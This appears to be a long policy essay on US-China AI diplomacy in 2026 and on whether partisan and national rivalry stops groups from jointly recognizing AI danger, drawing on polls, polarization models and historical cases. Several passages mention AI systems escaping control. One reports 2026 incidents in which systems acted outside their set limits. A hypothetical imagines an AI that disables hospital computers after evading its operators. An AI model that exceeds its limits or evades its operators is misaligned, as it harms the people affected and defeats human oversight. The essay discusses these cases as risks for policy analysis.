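The Chinese and American governments, much like the American parties, agree most on whether there is a danger and least on what to do about it and whom to trust. Among the dangers, they agree most clearly about misuse. After the September summit, Wang said that the two presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). In May, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. The two governments can oppose such groups together without either admitting that its own AI is dangerous. Loss of control is harder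 to discuss, because a system that escaped would probably belong to one of them.

### The dialogue since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments had tried to talk about AI before. According to Fudan University, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a dialogue, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Geneva talks stalled and recommends sending technical experts along with senior officials this time.

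Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement before the White House formally did (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Expectations were modest; the analyst Paul Triolo thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

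The American and Chinese governments have even used different names for the technology. At their September summit in Washington, the two presidents established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). But the two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American text uses "SI" and the Chinese text uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American phrase (Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*).

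Researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far more capable than any human, but the American government now uses it for all AI. An agreement to report "SI incidents" could therefore cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a system that no one can switch off. Unless officials define an incident, each government can decide for itself what to report.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

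Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents agreed on minimum guardrails, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

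The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That limit would make a machine less likely to start a war by mistake, but it would not restrain a company's most capable system, which could escape control without any connection to the armed forces. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe the presidents' conversation but not a session between experts, so the planned November round of the dialogue may have consisted of little more than that conversation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

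### Why a rival's warning may count for little

After the September summit, Trump said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. He added that he would prefer not to combine the two countries' AI efforts because, he said, the country in the lead doesn't give its rival access.

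Some people suspect the United States in the same way. In July, a commentator named Chen told Asia Times that Washington was using the talks to push through global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries, and that it would not compromise on what China really wanted, such as easier access to technology. Even if Trump and Chen are both right about the other side's interests, they could still be wrong about AI.

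It is reasonable to discount a warning from someone who would benefit if others heeded it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI development is dangerous enough to stop, and another country then proposes that everyone slow down. How far she should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the country would make this proposal if AI development were that dangerous, divided by the probability that it would make the proposal if AI development were not.

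| Who proposes the slowdown | Proposes it if danger is real | Proposes it if danger is not real | Likelihood ratio | Official's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country that is behind and would gain time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| A country that is ahead and would lose its lead | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 83% |

In this invented example, a proposal from the leading country is far more persuasive because that country has little reason to make one unless the danger is real. But for the same reason, the leading country is less likely to make one. The effect also depends on that country offering to slow itself down. If it proposed rules that let it stay ahead, its rivals would have as much reason to be suspicious as Trump has.

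China weakens its warnings about AI when it combines them with other demands. At the September summit, Xi asked China and the United States to stop erecting barriers against each other in AI (Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026)). Cooperation on safety may require some exchange of technology, but an American official who hears China ask for both can easily conclude that it mainly wants chips. A Chinese offer to limit its own most capable systems would be harder to dismiss.

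But national suspicion can't fully explain Trump's reaction, because he also rejected warnings from the head of an American AI company. He might have dismissed the same warning from anyone. Leaders mention a rival's motives in public, but their remarks don't show how much those motives affect what they believe. An experiment like the one on the HPV vaccine could isolate the effect of the speaker's nationality. It would give Americans and Chinese the same statement about loss of control, attributed at random to an American, Chinese or Swiss scientist.

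### When falling behind seems worse

A government can fully believe a warning about AI and still refuse to act on it. Suppose it rates the harm of an AI catastrophe at 100 and the harm of domination by its rival at 40. If it keeps racing to build AI, it sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, for an expected harm of 20. If it stops alone, the rival races on, and the government sees a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that the rival dominates, for an expected harm of 15 plus 20, or 35. The government will keep racing because the expected harm is lower, even though it believes the risk of catastrophe is higher.

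New evidence of danger wouldn't necessarily persuade the government to stop racing. If the evidence doubled both chances of catastrophe, the expected loss would be 40 from racing and 50 from stopping alone. The government would be much more alarmed but would still race. But if both countries stopped, the expected loss would fall close to zero. Fear of the rival can matter as much as fear of AI. With the original figures, the government would be indifferent between racing and stopping alone if it rated domination by its rival at 10 instead of 40.

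Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen show how fear of AI can become a reason to race. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the danger comes from Chinese AI, more evidence of danger strengthens the argument for building American AI faster. Two governments could then both say that advanced AI is dangerous while each is referring only to the other country's AI.

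Polling gives some support to the idea that people rank the two fears. Goddard reports that in Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Some of those who saw the possibility must have opposed such a slowdown, unless almost all its opponents came from the other 37%. The published summary doesn't show how the two answers overlap.

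### How Americans answer when a question mentions China

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think it important that the United States be the world leader in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said this was extremely or very important. Another 32% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said it was somewhat important, while 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it mattered little or not at all.

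Fear that China is winning probably doesn't explain this difference, since only 30% of Republicans thought China's AI was more advanced, compared with 43% of Democrats. Among all adults, 36% put China ahead, 12% put the United States ahead and a third were unsure. But Trump says the country is "leading by a lot" (Hindustan Times' *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*). Americans disagree about the importance of leadership even more by age than by party, with 56% of people aged 65 or over calling it highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

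Pew's question mentioned no cost. Other pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and the lead, and their wording varies a great deal.

| Poll | What people would gain | What they might lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | World leadership in AI | Nothing mentioned | Highly important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats |
| Politico, May 2026 | Safe and well-regulated AI | China develops faster | Trump voters outside MAGA: 54% for safety. MAGA Trump voters: 42% for safety, 42% for speed |
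| Politico, September 2026 | Less risk that AI destroys humanity | The country slows down and potentially falls behind | Americans split |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | The lead potentially passes to China | Majority of voters for stricter rules |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home | American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules, across party lines |

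Politico's May question asked people to choose between safety, even if China developed AI faster, and speed to beat China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. According to Politico's *Poll*, Trump's MAGA voters were evenly split, while his other voters preferred safety. MAGA voters were also more satisfied with the president's efforts, as 55% thought his administration had done enough to ensure American leadership, compared with 43% of his other voters and 26% of Kamala Harris's voters. Some MAGA voters may have chosen speed because they trusted Trump, not because they feared China more.

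In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, where he works. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. Swartz doesn't give the exact shares in his account, so we can't tell whether the Republican margin was large.

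The contrast with Politico's September result may reflect public opinion that month, when AI was constantly in the news, but the different questions could also explain it. "Stricter rules" could mean labels or privacy protection, while slowing down necessarily means giving up speed. The risk of "potentially" losing the lead to China may sound small. People often want both restrictions on AI and a lead over China until a pollster makes them choose. In Change Research's 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

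None of these questions tests whether people would accept a slowdown if China verifiably slowed down too, which may be the most useful thing to ask. People who oppose slowing down alone but would accept a joint slowdown believe the danger is real and fear China. Those who oppose both may doubt the danger or expect China to cheat, and pollsters could distinguish these two reasons by asking whether people would trust inspections.

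Rivalry with China can widen the gap between the parties. When Democrats propose a pause, opponents can reply that it would let China win, an argument that is more persuasive to Republicans because they care more about leading in AI. Republicans who already fear AI can then reject a pause without changing their view of the danger. Others may start to doubt the danger, as solution aversion predicts. Concern about China could also explain much of why, among voters who see the danger, Trump voters seem less willing to pause than Harris voters.

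Rivalry with China sometimes brings Democrats and Republicans together. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, expects incoming Democratic committee leaders to push for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, but it also hopes Congress will press the White House to negotiate over AI safety. Chip controls might slow AI development in China, but they would not slow it in the United States.

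### Whether rivals can share a fear

Pessimists can argue that rivalry affects what governments know as well as what they want. The best evidence of danger would probably come from the most advanced systems, which each country has reasons to keep secret. A government that reported that an AI had escaped would reveal how capable its systems were and might face demands to shut them down. If it kept quiet, the other government would have less evidence of danger and more reason to keep racing. Politicians who took a foreign warning seriously could expect opponents at home to accuse them of helping the enemy. On this view, the two governments may never both have the same facts and be free to admit what those facts imply.

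But governments can fear the same danger without trusting each other. Neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from an AI that obeyed no one. Bessent made a similar point about military AI when he said that keeping humans involved had "nothing to do with competition". The two countries agreed on keeping humans involved within days of a new dispute over chips. They agreed on an incident channel two days after Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). MacCarthy and Schonander recommend building on such narrow shared interests. They would limit talks to exchanging technical practices, leaving out export controls and anything like an arms-control treaty.

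The Cold War is a test of both views. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union saw this as a way to preserve the American monopoly and refused. In 1949 it tested its own bomb. Chen's complaint about American AI rules in 2026 is much the same as the Soviet complaint about American nuclear rules.

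In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 they limited some of their missiles. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The two countries remained rivals throughout, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. So rivals can agree that something is dangerous, and even accept limits on it, while they continue to compete.

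The nuclear case is less encouraging about speed. The test ban came 17 years after the failed American proposal, even though everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No comparable event has shown what loss of control over AI would look like. By 1963 the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, so accepting a limit no longer meant accepting an American monopoly. A country that believes it is well behind in AI may feel unable to accept limits until it catches up.

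Two countries could build thousands of nuclear weapons and survive as long as neither used them, but an advanced AI might escape control while its developers were still building or testing it. A hotline can't prevent such an accident, though it can stop one government from mistaking it for an attack. Each country could also detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests from far away, whereas it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the computers inside are training a dangerous AI or doing ordinary work.

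## Whether disasters and common threats bring divided groups together

Parties and governments that cannot agree about AI danger in advance might still agree after a disaster. People who work on AI safety often use "warning shot" for an event in which an AI system does serious, visible harm but people can still respond. On the hopeful view, a warning shot would end the argument by giving people indisputable evidence and a common enemy, so that being a Republican or a Democrat would matter less than being an American or a human being.

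A disaster might reduce hostility between the parties without convincing both that AI is dangerous. It might also convince both of the danger while they dislike each other as much as before. Shared recognition requires only that they accept the danger.

The best-known case is the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks to 90% less than two weeks later. A Pew poll in late September found that 78% of Democrats approved. Congress authorized military force within three days, with only one vote against.

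The unity did not last. The political scientist Rachel Myrick points out that within two years the gap between Republicans and Democrats had become wider than ever before, both in approval of the president and in how members of Congress talked about foreign adversaries.

But even a few weeks of unity could be useful. In that time, Congress could pass an emergency law, or a government could order companies to switch off certain systems. A few weeks would be too short to negotiate a treaty or to sustain a costly limit on AI against later opposition.

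### A model of a shared threat

In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked why Americans had not united against COVID-19. They built a computer model of a legislature with 100 members, split evenly between two parties. Each member has a position on ten issues, from −1 (extreme opposition) to +1 (extreme support). The positions are random at first, so the parties do not differ.

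At every step, the computer picks a member and a colleague who influences her. The distance between them is

D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance).

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 between parties. Issue distance runs from 0 to 1, and β is the importance of party. The probability that the colleague attracts her is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(10(D − (1 − α)))),

where α is her intolerance of disagreement. If he attracts her, she moves part of the way towards him on every issue. If he repels her, she moves away from him on every issue. Members who are already similar therefore become more alike, while those who differ move further apart.

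The outside shock is an eleventh issue, such as a pandemic or a foreign attack, on which everyone strongly agrees at first. Its weight, between 0 and 1, is how much it counts compared with party and the ten older issues. This agreement reduces the distance between any two members. The table gives the effect on colleagues from opposite parties when α and β are both 0.5, as in the paper's shock experiment. It assumes that the shock takes its weight proportionally from everything else.

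| Weight of the shock | Chance of attraction, moderate disagreement (issue distance 0.2) | Chance of attraction, sharp disagreement (issue distance 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 85% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 91% |

At a weight of 0.45, members who disagree moderately usually attract each other, but members who disagree sharply repel each other about half the time. Each repulsion also weakens their agreement about the threat. In the sharply divided pair, a single repulsion would move a member's position on the threat from +1 to about +0.5 on average. She then has less in common with the next colleague she meets, so that colleague is more likely to repel her. Disagreement about the older issues can therefore spread to the threat, even though agreement about the threat can also spread to the older issues.

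Macy and colleagues found two critical shock strengths. A shock above the higher one nearly always reunites the legislature, even from close to full polarization, and a shock below the lower one almost never does, even when members are barely polarized. Between the two, a shock that would reunite a moderately divided legislature often fails in a sharply divided one. An already fairly polarized legislature had about an even chance of recovering after a shock of weight 0.45, so two runs with identical settings could end in opposite ways.

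Removing the original cause of polarization may not reverse it either. Strong party loyalty can sort members into two camps on the issues, but they then disagree about the issues themselves. With moderate intolerance, members in the model stayed polarized even when party no longer mattered at all. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) also found that polarization is hard to reverse once it passes a tipping point.

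### What the model assumes

The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on repulsion, meaning that members move away from the views of colleagues they dislike. If members merely ignored those colleagues, their initial agreement about the threat would survive. The evidence for repulsion in real politics is mixed. Researchers found signs of a backlash over climate change but almost none against Trump's policy positions.

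The model's members also learn about the threat only from one another, whereas people in a real disaster would keep seeing hospitals fill up or power stations fail. Its results are therefore too pessimistic for disasters that keep producing clear evidence. But they are also too optimistic, because the model starts with everyone agreeing about the threat, which is far from certain for an AI incident.

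The model has no party leaders, lobbyists or voters, and any member can influence any other, so it resembles a small legislature more than a country. Macy and colleagues do not claim that it predicts real events accurately, and they have not fitted it to data.

The results of other models depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (2021), a shock pushes everyone's opinions in the same direction. It reduces polarization only if it comes before groups of extremists have formed or is strong enough to bring everyone within the range of disagreement that people tolerate. After a weak shock, the population ends up as polarized as it would have been without one. In *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (2021), an economic collapse can end severe polarization if people are willing to take risks, but not if they are cautious or indifferent to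 risk.

### Tests with foreign threats

In 2021 Myrick published three tests of whether foreign threats unite Americans. For the first, she used software to guess the party of members of Congress from their remarks about a foreign country. The software is right about half the time if the parties talk alike, and more often if they talk differently. She examined 71 crises that 30 countries triggered for the United States between 1873 and 2015. Crises did not consistently make the parties talk more alike. They seem to have done so in the distant past, but recent crises have coincided with slightly more division.

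Her second test used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. The party gap in presidential approval narrowed during crises, but only by about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had disappeared and the rest could have been due to chance. Crises that led to military violence may have had longer-lasting effects. Election years affected the gap two to four times as much as crises did. This is discouraging because the AI warnings of September 2026 came less than two months before the midterms.

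The third test was an experiment in June 2019 with 2,500 adults. One-fifth read nothing, and the others read a report on military, spying and cyber threats from China. Half of these readers learned that the report came from nonpartisan experts, and the other half learned that it came from the Trump administration.

Compared with the gap among people who had read nothing, the gap between the parties on whether China was a threat was about a third as large when the experts gave the warning and twice as large when the Trump administration gave it. Trump's name made Republicans more alarmed, while Democrats were about as alarmed as if they had not read the report. Democrats did not become less alarmed, which again suggests that the tipping-point model may exaggerate repulsion.

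The experts did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer on whether military force against China would be acceptable, so the warning could lead them to agree about the danger without agreeing on how to respond. None of the reports significantly reduced hostility between the parties, including versions that described China as a threat to democracy and human rights.

A later experiment, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, tested warnings about China from the Biden and Trump administrations, which had described the threat in similar terms. Warnings from either administration raised support for an assertive foreign policy by roughly the same amount in both parties. They did not reduce polarization by the usual measures, since the gap between the parties did not close and their hostility toward each other did not change. But a warning about AI that raised alarm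 equally in both parties might still make the less worried party worried enough to act.

*Us And Them* (2025) proposes that a foreign danger rallies Americans when it is vivid and the leaders of both parties agree about it. In its survey experiments, vivid threats alone did not reduce polarization, so agreement between leaders may also be needed.

### Wildfires and votes

A wildfire a few kilometres from home is harder to ignore than a foreign threat described in a survey. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared how Californians near and far from recent wildfires voted on climate measures, so it did not rely on what people tell pollsters. It used four ballot measures from three elections, and each measure would have cost money. One, in 2006, proposed taxing California's oil producers to pay for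 $4 billion of clean-energy programmes.

Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometres. The effect came mostly from areas that voted Democratic and was close to zero in areas dominated by Republicans, so the fires probably widened the political division between communities.

The study compares areas, so it cannot show how individual Republicans reacted. It also measures support for a remedy, not belief in a danger. A Republican who lost his house might have become terrified of fires but voted against a tax on oil because he blamed poor forest management. Or he might have accepted that warming made fires worse but thought a state tax would do nothing to stop warming. Votes alone don't show whether people opposed the tax for reasons like these or because they refused to believe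 in climate change.

### COVID-19 in two countries

COVID-19 was a much larger shock than a wildfire, and evidence of the danger kept arriving for years. American leaders divided over it early. The political scientist Jon Green and colleagues studied tweets by members of Congress from the first months of 2020. Democrats discussed the virus more often and emphasized public health and workers, while Republicans focused more on China and business.

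Voters were already divided over COVID-19 by the third week of March 2020, when Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 adults. Party was associated with how much people worried, how they protected themselves and what they wanted the government to do. Differences in local deaths did not account for these associations.

Behaviour also differed by party. Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million phones a day and found that counties that voted for Trump in 2016 practised 14% less physical distancing between March and May 2020 than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. Rural life explains some differences of this kind, but a county's vote was more strongly associated with distancing than its population density or case numbers were. The gap grew over those months, even as evidence about the virus accumulated.

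In Canada, Eric Merkley and colleagues found that no member of Parliament played down the virus on social media in the early months. Party also made little difference to whether Canadians took the virus seriously and kept their distance. The virus was the same in both countries, so the contrast supports the idea that people divide when their leaders do. But the countries differ in many other ways, including their health systems. Canadian unity also had limits, since by early 2022 Canadians were arguing bitterly over vaccine mandates.

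Even in the United States, Republicans and Democrats took some joint action on COVID-19 without agreeing on how dangerous the virus was. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion, which sent money to households and businesses. An AI disaster might similarly produce quick agreement to compensate victims but no agreement to restrain the systems that caused the harm.

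### The AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their systems had acted outside the limits set for them. In September, a departing researcher and the heads of leading AI companies also warned the public. These events were far smaller than a pandemic or a terrorist attack, and hardly any voters felt the consequences. They can show how Americans respond to a mild shock, but not how they would respond to a catastrophe.

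To measure the response, researchers would need polls that asked an identically worded question shortly before July and again after September, with separate results for each party. No pollster appears to have published such polls on the danger of AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) provides the best baseline. It found that Democrats were slightly more concerned than Republicans in June, but Pew has not yet published later results.

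YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023. Concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. This one-sided rise may have happened before the incidents, even though it looks like a response to them. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI among liberal Democrats had already risen almost as much by June. Pew and YouGov asked different questions, however, so comparing their results cannot show what happened over the summer.

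Another repeated question is about a different harm, AI's effect on the environment. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports Associated Press figures showing that the share of Democrats who were highly concerned rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026. About 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned in September 2026, but without an earlier Republican figure, we can't tell whether the gap between the parties changed.

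Polls that used different wording are no substitute for asking the same question before and after an event. CBS News reported that views of AI did not closely follow party in a YouGov survey conducted on 16–18 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that, in a survey that began on 18 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. An analyst who treated the first survey as the "before" and the second as the "after" would wrongly conclude that an event between them had polarized opinion.

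Even two perfectly matched polls might miss a real change in the gap between the parties. If each poll included 350 supporters of each party, the gap would have to change by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A poll that interviewed the same people twice could detect smaller changes.

The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos offers weak support for the view that common threats bring divided groups together. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% of Americans, including majorities across partisan groups, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Far fewer saw a high risk of human extinction, and the parties differed on that question. Perhaps people agree more readily about harms that have already happened. But hacking was a familiar crime long before AI, and nobody knows how the parties would have answered in June.

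Within a day of the researcher's resignation on 8 September, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had called for legislation. On 14 September, Trump called the fear a hoax. If Myrick's experiment is a guide, a warning that reaches voters through this kind of dispute is likely to divide them. But some of the warnings reached voters through company executives and scientists, and Steve Bannon, appearing alongside Bernie Sanders, gave Republicans a warning from their own side.

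### Why people could dispute an AI disaster

On September 11, millions of people watched the attack on television, and within days few Americans doubted that terrorists had planned it. An AI incident may be much harder to interpret. Suppose an AI system disables hospital computers in ten states for three days. The outage would be obvious, but most of the evidence about its cause would be in technical records held by the company that built the system. Engineers may disagree about whether the system pursued an aim of its own, followed a careless instruction or escaped from a badly designed test.

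These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different levels of danger. Better procedures might prevent another incident if the main cause was a badly configured test, but if the system deliberately evaded its operators, the next system might do so more skilfully. A politician who wants to play down the danger can choose the first explanation without denying anything that happened.

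The public may also blame people instead of the technology, such as a reckless company, a criminal who gave the system its instructions, or a foreign government that stole it. Many Americans would find this plausible. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Some politicians already blame people. In September, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, told supporters that technology oligarchs were a bigger threat than AI robots.

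Each explanation has its own remedy. People who blame the company may want lawsuits or a licensing agency, while those who blame criminals may want longer prison sentences. Those who suspect China may want faster American development, because better AI might defend the hospitals next time. Only some of these remedies would make loss of control less likely. Both parties could be horrified by the attack on the hospitals and still support policies that cancel each other out.

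If engineers end an AI incident by switching off the system on the third day, some people will see a narrow escape and others will see proof that people can control AI. Repeated incidents that end well could even reassure the public. But an AI disaster that nobody could dismiss might involve a system that people can no longer switch off, and agreement about the danger would then come too late.

Governments could reduce the dispute over causes by deciding before a disaster who will investigate it, as many countries do for plane crashes. The investigators would need access to the company's records and enough independence for both parties to trust them. That trust would have to come from outside party politics, since about 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times trusted neither party on AI. In Myrick's experiment, nonpartisan experts brought Republicans and Democrats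 closer together on how dangerous China was, but not on whether to use force against it. An independent report on an AI disaster might likewise bring the parties closer on what had happened, but not on what to do about it.

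## How much agreement is needed to act

The damage from politicization depends on how many actors must agree and how long they must keep agreeing. A company can switch off its own AI system while the parties argue about it, but a treaty needs the consent of people who may agree on almost nothing else. The last step of the politicization argument, that divided people will agree too late to stop a dangerous system, is therefore weaker for actions that need very little agreement.

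### Average concern and joint recognition

Suppose two actors, such as two parties, must both act to stop a dangerous system, and each has a 0.6 chance of recognizing the danger in time. If their judgments are independent, the chance that both recognize it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If their judgments are linked, that chance can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. It can't exceed 0.6, because they can't both recognize the danger more often than either one does. It can't fall below 0.2, because each has a 0.4 chance of missing the danger, so the chance that at least one misses it is at most 0.8.

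| How the two judgments are linked | Both recognize the danger | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| As opposed as possible | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Two parties that trust the same investigators will tend to be right or wrong together. If each party instead grows doubtful when the other becomes alarmed, the chance that both recognize the danger can fall by two-thirds with no change in average concern, so a poll that tracked only the average would not show the drop.

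Politicization can be useful when one actor is enough to stop a system, though it is harmful when every actor must agree. In the right-hand column, where either actor could stop the system alone, opposed judgments would help because one actor would always notice the danger. An opposition party, for example, has a motive to look for dangers that the government ignores.

Adding actors makes joint recognition more fragile. If three actors each have a 0.6 probability of recognizing the danger, the chance that all three do can fall to zero when their judgments are opposed. Greater concern makes joint recognition more robust. If two actors each have a 0.9 probability, both recognize the danger at least 80% of the time, however their judgments are linked.

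Both parties also have to recognize the danger at the same time. Pew's polls offer some evidence that people worry about AI mainly when their opponents are in power. If so, each party could be alarmed half the time, but never when it controls the government.

### Why threatened states fail to respond

Governments have faced a similar problem when a neighbouring state became dangerous. Many theorists of international relations expect a threatened state to "balance" by building up its forces or finding allies. In *Unanswered Threats*, the political scientist Randall Schweller (2004) points out that states often don't, and calls this underbalancing. A state underbalances when it fails to recognize a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or reacts too weakly.

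Schweller writes that states sometimes fail to recognize a threat, but more typically see the danger and do nothing, and more typically still respond inadequately (quoted in *Unanswered Threats*, Resnick's 2007 review of Schweller's later book). If AI follows the same pattern, getting everyone to accept the danger would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats*, the 2006 book, explains underbalancing by four conditions inside a country.

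- **Elite consensus** is agreement among leaders about whether there is a threat, what kind of threat it is and what to do about it.
- **Elite cohesion** is the absence of lasting divisions among leaders, for example by party, religion or ideology. Where cohesion is low, some leaders may even work with the foreign enemy against their rivals at home.
- **Social cohesion** is solidarity among the public.
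- **Government vulnerability** is the risk that the government, or the whole political system, will fall.

R. McKay Stangler explains in E-International Relations' *Review* that the first two conditions mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance, while the other two affect whether it can raise the money and soldiers. A state can therefore fail to balance because its leaders are feuding, even if the public is united, or because its citizens won't follow a united government.

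Leaders can also agree about the threat but disagree about how to respond. Luke Herrington describes a British example in *Unanswered Threats* (E-International Relations). By the later 1930s British leaders agreed that Germany was dangerous, but some wanted to pursue appeasement more actively, while Winston Churchill's supporters wanted an alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Voters who had lived through the Depression wanted money spent on social programmes instead of weapons.

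Sometimes leaders reject a remedy because it would help their opponents at home. Between 1877 and 1898, French republicans were reluctant to spend more on the army because they feared that strengthening it would help the Church and the royalists regain power. Schweller argues that France balanced better against Germany once those groups had lost their influence. That timing is debatable, since France allied with Russia in 1894, when republicans supposedly still had these fears. Even so, their reluctance resembles solution aversion, except that the republicans could fully believe in the German threat and still refuse to pay for the army.

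### France in the 1930s

France had stronger reasons than most countries to fear Adolf Hitler, who came to power in Germany in 1933. French leaders nevertheless divided into three camps, according to Herrington's review. Optimists thought Hitler was only posturing. Realists and pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but wanted nearly opposite policies. Realists thought that nothing short of a threat of war would stop him, while pessimists would have let Germany take eastern Europe in the hope of keeping peace in the west.

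Party hatred made agreement harder to reach. In 1936 Léon Blum became France's first socialist and first Jewish prime minister, at the head of the left-wing Popular Front coalition. According to The New York Review of Books, hostility to him led nationalist deputies to declare that "only Hitler can save France from the Left". A deputy who believed this would see arming against Germany as helping the left.

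The public was divided too, by class and ideology, and governments were too weak to lead it. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, a border region where treaties barred them. France was weeks away from an election, and its caretaker government did not use force. When Germany annexed Austria two years later, France had no government, because the prime minister had resigned a few days earlier.

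The most obvious remedy was an alliance with the Soviet Union. France signed a mutual assistance pact with Moscow in May 1935, under a government that included the conservative Pierre Laval, but never added the military agreement that the Soviets wanted. The political scientist Mark Haas, who has studied why such alliances fail, argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* that the further apart two states' leaders are ideologically, the more threatening they find each other (reviewed in Redd 2007).

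By that reasoning, a French conservative might fear communist Russia more than he feared Germany. But ideological enemies do sometimes ally. *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (Haas 2021) argues that whether they do depends on how their ideologies differ and on how vulnerable each state is to ideological change at home. *Frenemies*, also by Haas, applies this to Britain and France's failure to ally with the Soviet Union in the 1930s.

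French republicans despised autocracy but allied with the Russian tsar in 1894, and probably few of them worried that tsarism would spread to France. Communism, however, could spread there. The French Communist Party won 72 seats in the 1936 election, and about two million workers went on strike that summer. A military agreement with Moscow could now look like a victory for the French left, so it had become a partisan issue even among people who accepted that Germany was a threat.

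### What historians dispute

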